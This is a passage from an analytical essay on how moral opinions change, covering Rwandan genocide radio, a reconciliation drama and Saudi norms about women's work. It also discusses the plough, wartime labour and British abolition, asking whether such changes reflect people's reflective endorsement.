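Rwanda has a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority, which made up about 10% of the population in 1991. In April 1994, someone shot down the plane of the Hutu president. Extremists seized the government within days, and by July soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. For most Rwandans, radio was the only source of news. The most popular station, RTLM, belonged to the extremists' circle. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them, and made clear that nobody would be punished for taking part.

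In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how many people took part in the violence because of the station. Rwanda is so hilly that one village may receive a signal while the next does not. He calculated how much of each village's area the signal reached, and measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by other individuals.

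Participation was 12 to 13% higher for each additional standard deviation of radio coverage, or about 23 percentage points of a village's area. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, 10% of the total, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had good reception, and he estimates that these spillovers accounted for 16,000 militia members, compared with 6,000 whom the broadcasts influenced directly.

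Villages with good reception might have been more violent for another reason, such as open country that is easier for a militia to cross. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore checked reception of another station, which did not call for killing, and found no effect on violence. The difference apparently came from the content of the broadcasts.

Danning objects that reception is only a stand-in for listening. Other researchers had surveys or subscription data showing that people with a better signal listened more, but he finds no such evidence for Rwanda. The signal also reached only 10% of the area in the median village, and it covered at least half the area in only 104 of 1,065 villages. He adds that other researchers have struggled to find a significant link between the station and participation in the killing.

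In a test that resembles a backtest, he also checked whether adding radio reception to a statistical model of the violence improved its predictions for villages outside the data used to fit it. It did not. This weakens the case for a large effect but does not rule out a smaller one. If the station added 10% to the violence, that would matter a great deal to the people affected, but it could easily be too small to improve the predictions because the other differences between villages are much larger.

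The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, concluded that the station prompted a limited number of attacks and encouraged some key people. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* discusses his view that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence, and points out that an estimate of the station's average effect can't disprove it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Yanagizawa-Drott also thinks the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders who then recruited others in person. The figure of 51,000 is uncertain, and because it counts participants, it is weak evidence of how many people changed their beliefs.

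Some listeners may have joined the killing without believing anything new about Tutsis. The station told them that they could kill and take their victims' property without punishment, and that the government expected them to. That was enough reason to take part for someone who already wanted a neighbour's land or feared the militia.

Other listeners probably did come to believe the broadcasters' claims that Tutsi civilians were conspiring with a rebel army and that Hutus had to strike first to defend themselves. Danning notes that such claims can seem reasonable during a war, because the consequences of ignoring a real threat are so severe. A frightened man might have weighed the reports as carefully as he could and still concluded that his neighbours were dangerous. In that case, the main fault was in his evidence, which was false but came from a station that listeners considered credible,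 rather than in his reasoning. Idealized endorsement excludes his conclusion, because he would not have reached it with better information.

### A drama about reconciliation

Ten years after the genocide, Rwandans began listening to *Musekeweya*, or New Dawn, a radio serial that a Dutch organisation produced to reduce prejudice and violence. It is about two fictional communities in conflict and a young couple, one from each, who try to make peace. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who later studied the Supreme Court's marriage ruling with Tankard, tested the serial's effects in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009).

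She paired communities and randomly chose one from each pair to hear the drama for a year, while the other heard a serial about health. Random assignment removes the main doubt about the studies of wartime radio, because who listened didn't depend on hills or earlier election results. Since both groups heard a radio drama, the pleasure of listening together can't explain the difference between them.

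By the end of the year, the drama had done little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it had changed their behaviour and their perceptions of norms, such as whether people should marry across group lines or speak up when they disagree. The researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of recordings and observed how its members decided to share them. Groups that had heard the health serial tended to leave the matter to a local official, while those that had heard *Musekeweya* argued more and were more inclined to manage the equipment together.

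The experiment covered few communities. People also listened in groups, so part of the effect may have come from seeing how their neighbours reacted. Rwandans might also have hesitated to tell an interviewer what they privately thought, but that caution would have affected their answers about norms too, and it would not explain what they did with the stereo.

Most people would welcome these changes, but reflection does not seem to have caused them. If listeners had become more tolerant by rethinking prejudice, their beliefs about it should have changed, and those beliefs hardly did. Listeners seem instead to have learned, or come to suppose, that others would accept a mixed marriage or an open disagreement. Perceived norms also affected behaviour in Saudi Arabia, where they held back women's work. A forecaster who understood how Rwandans respond to what they think their neighbours accept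 might have used that knowledge to predict both some of the killing in 1994 and the friendlier behaviour ten years later, though we approve only of the latter.

The drama also made people more willing to contradict each other and less ready to leave decisions to an official. People who argue openly hear more objections, so the drama may have made later reflection easier, even though the norm of open disagreement spread without much reflection.

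### Would they keep the belief if they knew its origin?

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a "critical theory test" for beliefs that people may hold because of someone else's power. The name comes from a tradition of social criticism that began in Frankfurt between the wars. Williams is mainly concerned with people who accept an unequal society as just because those who benefit from it have taught them to. He asks whether they would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. If they believe that the powerful deserve their power only because the powerful have made them believe it, their agreement does nothing to justify the arrangement. Carlsmith's example of Betty, who took up a cause to impress a friend, raises the same problem on a personal scale.

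Some Germans went through something close to this test. Alfons Heck rose high in the Hitler Youth and later wrote memoirs, which Voigtländer and Voth quote. He recalls that he and other small children swallowed their nationalist lessons "as naturally as our morning milk", and says that children of his age never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist. He had come to see his old beliefs as a product of his upbringing and no longer defended them.

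The committed antisemites in the 1996 survey are harder to judge. They knew they had grown up under the Nazis and had had fifty years to think about it, yet they kept their beliefs. They pass the test if it only requires knowing where a belief came from, but Williams asks what people would believe if they *properly* understood the origin. A man can know that he went to a Nazi school and still think his teachers happened to be right about Jews. To understand properly, he would have to see that his teachers would have said the same things whether or not those things were true, and that he never had any better grounds for believing them.

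In Rwanda, the test works well for a man who acted out of fear. If he learned that the reports of a plot by his neighbours were invented, he would have no reason left to believe in the plot. The test doesn't help with a man who wanted his neighbour's land, because his only belief that depended on the broadcasts may have been that he would go unpunished, which was correct.

The attitudes changed by the reconciliation drama might survive reflection. Suppose a woman learns that she began to accept mixed marriages because a radio serial made her think her neighbours accepted them. She might be embarrassed, but she could also reply that the marriages harm nobody and that she is glad she stopped objecting. People can therefore endorse a belief on reflection even if they didn't acquire it through reflection. This gives some support to the hope that historical opinion change tracks reflection despite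 its many bad causes, but it doesn't justify using the historical record alone, because the record would not contain her reply.

### True beliefs from bad sources

The main difficulty with the test is that a belief with a bad origin may still be true. The Nazi regime also campaigned against smoking, partly because it wanted a healthy "race". A German who learned from that campaign that cigarettes are dangerous learned something true. If he dropped the belief on discovering why the regime had promoted it, he would commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from.

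When people learn that a source is bad, the sensible response is to stop relying on it and look for other evidence. The smoker would find plenty of evidence for his belief, while the man who believed in a Jewish conspiracy would find none. On this reading, people use Williams's test to choose which beliefs to re-examine, and then use the evidence to decide whether to keep them. This makes the test much more reasonable but less useful as an independent check on a forecast, because how the re-examination would end is itself a question about idealized endorsement.

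The problem is worse for moral beliefs, because they have no equivalent of the statistics on lung cancer. Most people learned that stealing is wrong from parents who could punish them, long before they could weigh reasons. If people had to discard everything they learned this way, they would have few values left with which to examine the rest. Williams's concern with power helps somewhat. Nazi lessons about race served the regime that taught them, while parents who teach a child not to steal are mostly not protecting their own position. But parents gain from having obedient children, and every government has an interest in what its schools teach.

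Germans born after the war also learned about Jews at school, under governments that wanted them to reject antisemitism. Most would probably keep their view if they were told this, and would defend it by saying that the Nazi claims were false and the persecution unjust. A loyal pupil in 1938 would have been just as confident that he would keep his beliefs if told how he came to them. The post-war pupils are right about the facts and have the better moral argument, but nobody could have discovered that from how either group came to its opinion.

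## Attitudes to women's work: economy, television and perceived opinion

The Nazi schools and the Rwandan radio station were meant to change what people thought. Opinion also depends on things people do for other reasons, such as adopting a farm tool or drafting men into an army. Attitudes to women's work are useful for studying such causes because they differ so much between countries. In surveys from 1999 to 2004, the share of people who agreed that "when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women" ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt.

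Women's work has also changed quickly within countries. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 who were in the labour force rose from 25% to 46%.

### The plough

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) traces part of the difference between countries in attitudes to women's work to how people farmed before industrialisation. It tests an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Ploughing takes grip and upper-body strength, and is hard to combine with looking after small children, especially when animals pull the plough. Men therefore did most of the fieldwork in places that used the plough, and women worked at home, whereas women did more of the farming where people used hoes and digging sticks. Boserup thought each division of labour gave rise to a belief about women's proper place, and that the belief survived after most people had left the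 land.

The economists used ethnographic records of 1,265 ethnic groups. The records describe plough use for 1,156 of them, 159 of which had ploughed. The economists matched 7,612 present-day languages to the groups and used population maps to estimate the share of people in each country or district whose ancestors ploughed. They then compared places, controlling for income, climate and several features of the older societies. The table's last column gives the estimated difference between a place where everyone's ancestors ploughed and one where nobody's did.

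| Outcome | Average | Difference with plough ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | 51% | −12 points |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | 35% | −15 points |
| Seats in parliament held by women | 12% | −5 points |
| People who say men have more right to scarce jobs | 46% | +19 points |

The first three rows compare countries, and the last compares individuals according to the district they live in.

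The cause might run the other way, if societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. To test this, the economists estimated the plough's effect using which crops each region's land suited. Ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet, and a region's soil and climate don't depend on what its people think about women. These estimates agreed with the original ones. The economists also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Children born and raised in the same country still differed according to whether their ancestors had ploughed, so present laws and job markets can't explain the whole difference.

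The evidence is weaker within countries. When Alesina and colleagues compared districts of the same country, the gap on the question about scarce jobs shrank from 19 points to 10, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The gap on whether men make better political leaders did not shrink. The gap in women's employment disappeared in the same survey data, but census records from eight countries, which identify each person's ethnic group, show an employment gap averaging about four points. Plough ancestry accounts for only about 6% of the variation in women's employment between countries. It can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors ploughed.

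Alesina and colleagues regard beliefs about women's roles as rules of thumb, which save people from working out the best course in every situation. Such a rule may have suited a family with a plough and an ox, but it is hard to see how it helps a family in which both partners could work in an office. So if people hold the belief only because their parents passed it on, its cause is non-reflective.

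Knowing which peoples had ploughed would help a forecaster predict attitudes in their countries today. It would help less in a backtest of how attitudes changed, because ancestry stays the same. The economists found that a similar gap in women's employment already existed in the 1950s and 1960s, before most of the recent change in rich countries, so something other than the plough must explain why so many more women went out to work afterwards.

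### War and material security

One possible cause is the Second World War, which took millions of American men out of their jobs and brought women in to replace them. *Mothers and Sons* (Fernández, Fogli and Olivetti, 2004) investigated whether this affected the next generation, and found that the wives of men whose mothers had worked were significantly more likely to work themselves.

That correlation could have other explanations, since a man whose mother worked may have grown up in a poorer family or a more liberal town. The economists therefore compared states that had sent different shares of their men to the war. In their companion paper, *Preference Formation and the Rise of Women's Labor Force Participation* (2004), they report that more women worked in states where the draft had taken more men, both in the generation that lived through the war and in the next one. Women in the next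 generation had been too young to take wartime jobs, but they could marry men whose mothers had taken them. States where working women had more children relative to other women also had more women at work twenty years later, as one would expect if a larger number of sons of working mothers led more women to work.

The comparison of states is better evidence than the simple correlation but not as good as an experiment. Draft boards often let farmers stay on their land, so states that sent fewer men also tended to be more agricultural, and their economies may have developed differently after the war.

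If the war did have this effect, too few of these sons were argued into their views to explain the pattern. The 2003 version of *Mothers and Sons* suggests two ways a working mother could have made the difference. She may have led her son to prefer a wife who worked, or made him a better partner for one, perhaps because he had learned to cook. In the second case his opinions need not have changed. The first is harder to classify. A boy who sees that his mother has a job and the family is fine has evidence against the claim that working mothers neglect their children, but he may also just have got used to her working.

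Ghenis relied on a broader economic explanation, from Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, when he treated the views of richer Americans as a preview of everyone's. Inglehart argued that people give priority to whatever they lack. Those who worry about food and safety value order and economic growth, while those who take both for granted care more about free choice and self-expression, and are more willing to accept that women should have the same choices as men. He also argued that these priorities form mostly in youth and change little afterwards, so prosperity changes a society's values slowly, through cohort replacement, as people who grew up secure replace people who did not.

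According to Alesina and colleagues, women's employment is high in the poorest countries, lower in middle-income countries, and higher again in rich ones. In 2000 the rate was 90.5% in Burundi and 59.5% in the United States, which ranked 47th of 181 countries. Many women in poor countries work because their families would otherwise go hungry, so values can't be inferred from how many women work, and these figures don't refute a thesis about values. The gap associated with the plough also remains between countries with the same income, so security does not eliminate older beliefs. Inglehart accepted that religious and historical traditions have lasting effects.

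Security might make reflection easier. Someone who works fourteen hours a day to feed her children has little time to reconsider what she learned about men and women. If she later has the time and changes her mind after reconsidering, her new opinion comes from reflection. But according to the first part of Inglehart's thesis, people value whatever they lack, so a woman who loses her savings should drift back towards her old priorities without having found any fault in the newer ones. We would need a separate reason to think that the secure woman understands the question better than the poor one, and doesn't just want different things.

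### Learning from other women's experience

Fernández (2013), in *Cultural Change as Learning*, explains changing attitudes to women's work as a response to evidence. In her model, women are uncertain about the long-run payoff from working, and each generation learns from the experience of earlier ones. Her 2011 manuscript describes this information as "noisy" signals, some private and some public. A daughter who sees that the working women around her have done well becomes more willing to work, and others then learn from her experience.

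Fernández built the model to explain why the share of American women at work followed an S-shaped curve over a century, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In *Nature or Nurture?*, Fogli and Veldkamp explain the slow start with a related model, in which women learn how a mother's job affects her children by observing employed women nearby. When few women work, there is little to observe, so women learn slowly. A woman who knows only one working mother, whose son is doing badly at school, learns almost nothing from his case because he could be struggling for many reasons. If she knows 25 working mothers, the margin of error in her estimate of the average effect is only a fifth as large as it would be with one.

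In Fernández's model, higher pay draws some women into work directly, and their experience then speeds up learning for everyone else. With suitable parameter values, the model reproduces the historical rise well.

If this is what happened, the rise had a largely reflective cause, and the tracking assumption is in good shape for this issue. The difficulty is that conformity produces the same curve. In a much simpler model than Fernández's, let *p* be the share of women who work, and suppose that women meet one another at random. The number of meetings between a woman who works and one who does not is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). If a fixed fraction of these meetings leads the second woman to take a job, then

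yearly change in *p* = *r* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *r* measures how often a meeting has that effect. With *r* = 0.1, the share grows by about half a percentage point a year when 5% of women work, by 2.5 points when half do, and by half a point again at 95%.

The equation is the same whether the second woman took a job because she saw her friend's children thriving or because she wanted to be like her friend. But if women learn from evidence, *r* should fall when the children of working mothers do badly, and could become negative, whereas it should stay much the same if women copy one another. The historical curve alone can't distinguish learning from copying, so the model's good fit is weak evidence for Fernández's learning explanation over the alternative.

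Even accurate learning is a limited guide to what people would endorse. Women learned from others' experience how working turned out in their own society. In the 1930s many American employers dismissed women when they married. A young woman who saw this and concluded that a career was a poor investment would have been right, but it was a poor investment partly because of an attitude to women's work that she might have rejected on reflection.

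### Cable television in Indian villages

Television also shows people how other women live. Cable brought rural India programmes in which women had more freedom than most viewers were used to. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, used repeated surveys of the same people over three years, during which some villages got cable and others did not, so they could check whether attitudes changed more in the villages that had just got it.

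The study found that after cable television arrived, people were less likely to call wife-beating acceptable and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. Women reported more say in their own lives and had fewer children. The study also found suggestive evidence that more young children went to school. It is more about women's status in general than about paid work, but the two are closely connected, since a woman who can't leave the house without permission can't easily take a job.

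Cable did not reach villages at random. Operators are likely to start where people have electricity and money, and attitudes there might have been changing anyway. Jensen and Oster argue that the villages that got cable were not already changing differently from the others. Iversen and Palmer-Jones later re-examined *The Power of TV* in a replication study, and a dispute followed over how well the data support its findings. The result is best regarded as plausible but unsettled until others find the same effect with better data.

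Suppose television did change the villagers' answers. They may have learned that women elsewhere live differently and that their families do not fall apart, which is relevant evidence, although most of what they saw was fiction. They may have admired the characters and wanted to be like them. Or they may have learned only which answers sound modern to an interviewer from the city. This last explanation would not easily account for a fall in births, since telling an interviewer something different does not change how many children a woman has. But births could also fall because couples spend their evenings watching television, or because they want to save for the things they see on it.

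### What Saudi husbands believed about other husbands

Few Saudi women worked outside the home in the 2010s, and husbands usually had the final word. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, suspected that many husbands did not object to women's work themselves but thought that other men did. (Yanagizawa-Drott also carried out the study of Rwandan radio.)

Researchers brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

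The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Afterwards, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers telephoned the men to ask what had happened since. The first row of the table covers all 500 men, and the other rows cover the 381 who completed the later interview.

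| Outcome | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess of support among neighbours | 44% | 57% |

The small difference in actual employment could be due to chance, but the other differences probably are not. The sign-up rate rose only among men who had guessed too low, from 21% to 34%.

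A man who has heard that most of his neighbours support women's work might want to sound supportive on the telephone, which could explain some of the later answers. A second experiment avoids this problem by using a company's records of who turned up for work. The company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The share who chose the mall job and turned up for it was 15% among women who were not told this and 11 percentage points higher among those who were.

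The researchers did not ask the husbands for their own opinion again after telling them the figure, so some may have changed their minds. But most had supported women working from the start, and the effect was just as large when the researchers left out those who had not. So the men mostly acted differently without changing their opinion, much as the reconciliation drama in Rwanda changed its listeners' behaviour more than their beliefs.

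Holding this opinion committed a man to fairly little. Among the men who were not told the figure, 77% preferred five dollars to a service that might find their wife a job. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, which largely confirmed that Saudis underestimate support for women's employment. The pattern was markedly different on three questions about how a woman's job affects her family. A student can think, without contradiction, that women should be allowed to work and that families are better off when they don't.

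### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people hide their real view and publicly state another to avoid disapproval or punishment. When many people do this and take each other's statements as sincere, the result is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one opinion and believe that most others hold the opposite. Bursztyn and colleagues mention research from 1968 in which most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

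Men can keep underestimating support for women's work simply because they don't discuss it. In another Saudi survey, many men said they rarely discussed with male friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work. These men underestimated support by a wide margin, while those who often discussed it were nearly right.

Kuran argues that such a situation can end suddenly because people differ in how many others must speak before they will. Suppose that ten husbands in a street all privately think their wives should be free to take a job. One will say so whatever the others do. Two will say so once two others have, and the remaining seven each need a different number of others to speak first, from three to nine. The first man speaks, nobody follows, and a visitor concludes that nine of the ten are opposed.

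Now one of the two men who were waiting for two others to speak becomes slightly braver and needs only one. He joins the first man. That makes two, which is enough for the other man waiting for two, and that makes three, which is enough for the next. Soon all ten have spoken. A small change in one man's willingness to speak was enough to raise public support from 10% to 100%, while private support stayed at 100% throughout.

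Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. The same reasoning explains why such changes are hard to forecast. The visitor could count public supporters for years without finding any trend. Even if he learned everyone's private opinion, he would know that support could rise to 100%, but not whether or when it would.

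A sudden change in what people say can therefore reveal an opinion they already held. Whether this brings public opinion closer to what people would endorse on reflection depends on how they formed their private views, which they may never have examined. People also hide contempt for a minority when they expect disapproval, and may start to express it when they discover that their neighbours share it. This could explain some of the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations. Some of the earlier rise could also have come from people who still disapproved but had learned to keep quiet.

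### Three changes that look the same in a survey

When a survey shows growing support for women's work, there are at least three possible explanations. People may have changed their principles, for instance by giving up the belief that a wife should obey her husband. They may have kept their principles and applied them to new circumstances. Or they may have supported women's work all along and only later become willing to say so.

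In each of three hypothetical towns of 100 adults, an interviewer asks whether mothers of young children should be free to take a job. In each town, 40 people say yes in the first survey and 70 say yes in the second, twenty years later.

In the first town, 30 people used to think that a mother's place was at home whatever the consequences, but no longer do. In the second, 30 people have always thought that mothers should work only if somebody looks after the children properly. There was no good childcare at the time of the first survey, but the town has since opened a good nursery. In the third, 70 people were in favour from the beginning, but 30 of them said no because they were afraid of what the neighbours would think, until the local newspaper published an anonymous poll.

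| Town | Said yes | Privately in favour | Changed their principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40, then 70 | 40, then 70 | 30 |
| Second | 40, then 70 | 40, then 70 | 0 |
| Third | 40, then 70 | 70, then 70 | 0 |

A model that predicted 70 would be correct in all three towns, but later events would affect support differently in each. If the nursery closed, support in the second town would return to 40, although nobody's moral judgement would have worsened. In the third town, a new fear of the neighbours could have the same effect. Support in the first town should survive both events, unless whatever changed people's principle changes it back.

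The towns also differ as evidence about reflection. Only in the first did people change their principles, and the survey does not show whether argument or television caused the change. People in the second town responded sensibly to a new fact, so the later survey is a fair guide to what they think about a town with a nursery but a poor guide for a town without one. An AI system that took the 70% as a general endorsement, and encouraged mothers to work wherever it operated, would go against a principle that 30 people had never changed. In the third town, opinion stayed the same and the earlier survey measured it badly.

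Real questions mix these possibilities. The question about scarce jobs specifies a circumstance, so a person's answer may depend on how she imagines a job shortage. In Saudi Arabia, the law required workplaces to have separate sections for men and women, and a man might have supported women's work only if the sections were separate. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore also asked about these partly segregated workplaces and got very similar results.

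Researchers can separate the three changes to some extent if they plan ahead. To find out whether circumstances explain a trend, they can ask about the principle and the facts separately. For example, one question could ask whether mothers should work if their children would be well cared for, and another could ask whether the children would be well cared for.

Researchers can use a list experiment to find out whether people are hiding their views, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in their national survey of about 1,500 Saudi men. Each man in one group sees a list of policies and reports only how many he supports. Men in another group do the same with a list that also includes women's work. If the first group supports 2.0 policies on average and the second 2.8, about 80% of the men support women's work, though no individual has revealed his answer. The survey's actual estimate was 80%, against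 82% when the researchers asked directly, so the men apparently answered the anonymous survey honestly and hid their opinion only from one another.

This affects which kind of backtest would register such a change. An earlier survey, the Arab Barometer, found in 2010 and 2011 that 77% of Saudi men supported women working outside the home. A model that predicted no change in men's survey answers over the next seven years would have been nearly right, but it would not have shown that many of them might act differently once they learned what the others thought. A benchmark built from books and newspapers, like ProgressGym, has the opposite weakness, because it contains only what people were willing to publish. If Saudi writers suddenly began to defend women's work, a model trained on their texts would register a major moral change, even though most of their readers had agreed with them for years.

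## The British campaign against slavery: argument and interest

The British campaign against slavery is probably the best candidate for a moral change that people brought about by argument. Around 1800, British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic. In 1787 a small group set out to turn the public against this trade with pamphlets, lectures and eyewitness testimony. By 1838 Parliament had banned the trade and freed the enslaved people of the British West Indies, at considerable cost to Britain.

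### Fifty years of petitions

Nine of the twelve founders of the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade were Quakers, according to *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023). The society relied heavily on petitions to Parliament. In Manchester, 11,000 people, about a fifth of the town, signed one in 1788.

The House of Commons rejected abolition in 1791 by 163 votes to 88 (It Wisnae Us, *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*). The next year Parliament received 519 petitions (National Library of Scotland), and more than 350,000 people signed them, according to New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007). This time the Commons voted to end the trade, but only after the home secretary, Henry Dundas, had added the word "gradually" to William Wilberforce's motion (Mullen, *Henry Dundas*, 2021). In an 1806 speech reprinted in African Business'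 *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011), an MP said of the 1792 vote that the country had "very much considered" the matter and that its "warm feelings" had then reached the House.

The House of Lords blocked the measure, and a conservative reaction to the French Revolution held the campaign back for some years (HistPhil's *New Works in the Field*, 2023). Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. An act of 1833 turned the enslaved people of the West Indies into "apprentices" and gave their owners £20 million in compensation. The apprentices gained full freedom in 1838.

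Figueroa and Fouka count at least 12,124 petitions between 1778 and 1833. They report that a fifth of the population signed one in 1833, but they define the population as men over 15 in one place and as all adults in another, which would about double the number of signers.

Nobody surveyed public opinion at the time. Petitions are the nearest substitute, but their number depends on who organised them. Scotland sent 185 of the 519 petitions of 1792, largely because the campaigner William Dickson had spent three months touring the country, according to It Wisnae Us, so the Scots may have felt no more strongly than the English. Defenders of the trade petitioned too, as UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes. One of Liverpool's MPs claimed to speak for 10,000 of its inhabitants. *The Breakthrough 1787–92* found no Liverpool petition with more than 2,320 names, and that one was never submitted.

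Pamphlets and newspapers have a similar defect, because they record only the opinions of people who wrote. This affects any model trained on historical text. Few enslaved people had the chance to write, although Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789. Enslaved people hardly needed persuading that slavery was wrong, so the change of opinion in these records is a change among free Britons.

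### Whether abolition suited British interests

The arguments may have mattered little if slavery had become unprofitable. The historian Eric Williams argued this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which Figueroa and Fouka summarise. Profits from the slave trade had helped to finance early industry, but industry then grew so much that the West Indies became a minor part of the economy. New sugar producers such as Saint-Domingue and Brazil cut into the planters' profits. The planters came to depend on subsidies and protected markets, which British manufacturers grew unwilling to tolerate. On this account, abolition succeeded because few powerful people still had a reason to resist it.

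Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the slave trade against its own economic interest. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) draws on his figures. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806, and their share was rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807, so they were not declining even in relative terms when Parliament acted.

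Williams's explanation may fit 1833 better. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. But Kaufmann and Pape attribute the British decline to abolition itself and call Williams's thesis discredited. Figueroa and Fouka note that recent research supports his separate claim about the role of slave wealth in early industry.

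Kaufmann and Pape also estimate Britain's losses from the effort to suppress the slave trade from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons died, mainly of disease. The average yearly economic losses were as follows.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
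| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The eight items actually add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may already be part of the figure for the slave trade. Either way, most of the cost is business British firms would otherwise have done. Patrols, diplomacy and compensation together come to only 0.14% a year, so the total depends heavily on how much trade Britain would have kept and how far the ships and money were put to other uses.

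Many Britons knew that abolition would be expensive. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Parliament later voted several times on whether to withdraw the naval patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan, which found that ideology was the main factor in support for keeping them. This generosity had limits, and in 1846 Parliament ended a policy that protected free-grown sugar from slave-grown competition and had cost British consumers over £5 million a year.

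These costs make hidden profit a poor explanation of the campaign. They are weaker evidence that people had weighed the arguments well, since nations have also borne heavy costs for conquest and religious war.

### A religious minority and a rising industry

Kaufmann and Pape give most of the credit to religion and party politics. The movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s, so they needed allies. In 1807 the ruling elite hoped that granting the Dissenters' demand would repair its damaged reputation. In 1832 the Dissenters gave the Whigs their margin of victory and could demand emancipation in return.

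Someone who fears divine punishment for slavery has a reason to oppose it and may have weighed that reason carefully. Believers and atheists will disagree about whether he would still have that fear if he were better informed. But an abolitionist who lost his faith could still object to what slavery did to the enslaved, so his conclusion need not depend on the belief that led him to it. The alliances are much harder to count as reflection, because how evenly the parties were balanced in 1832 has no bearing on whether slavery is wrong.

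Figueroa and Fouka emphasise manufacturers instead. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, finds that parishes sent more anti-slavery petitions as they industrialised. In the votes of 1833, MPs with industrial interests took the anti-slavery side more often than other MPs. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, whereas 30% of the merchants, 15% of the gentry and 7% of the titled nobles had links to slave ownership. The nobles were, if anything, less willing than the merchants to support abolition, even though a smaller share of them had such links, which suggests that income from slavery did not decide every vote. The nobles also appealed less often to harm and fairness in their speeches.

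On this account, British policy could change without anyone changing their mind, because people with certain values became richer and more powerful. This works much like cohort replacement and does not involve reflection. But a manufacturer with no money in sugar could also consider the arguments without financial pressure to favor one side, and most procedures for idealizing a person's views would remove that kind of pressure.

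### Reputation and honour

Britons may not have needed much persuading that slavery was wrong. Kaufmann and Pape say that by the mid-eighteenth century most had long considered it immoral. They add that principled defences died out after a court case in 1772 established that a slave became free on reaching Britain. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, points out that defenders of the trade avoided justice and talked about the economy. Without surveys, nobody can confirm how widespread the disapproval was, but if these writers are right, the public thought slavery wrong for decades and did nothing about it.

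In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes the timing of the campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath. The two sides in the war had blamed each other for slavery. Britain lost the war and some of its reputation as a defender of liberty, and on Brown's account, opposing the slave trade offered a way to recover that reputation.

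The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah also treats honour as central to moral change in *The Honor Code* (2010). In one of his cases, foot-binding in China, many parents knew the practice was cruel but continued it. Tam uses his work to argue that people usually do what their group expects, even against their own moral beliefs. She thinks British abolitionists succeeded by making the slave trade a matter of national shame.

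If so, a survey asking whether slavery was wrong would have shown little change between 1787 and 1807, and a backtest on that question would have had little change to predict. Moral opinion had changed earlier, in a period with even thinner records. People became more willing to act later. To predict when, a forecaster would have had to foresee that Britain would lose its American colonies, which is not evidence about whether slavery was wrong.

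Honour can also serve bad causes, since a nation can take pride in conquest. Tam accepts that groups rarely adopt a code of honour they consider grossly immoral, but this guards against bad codes only to the extent that the group's existing moral opinions are sound.

### How struggle can correct biased argument

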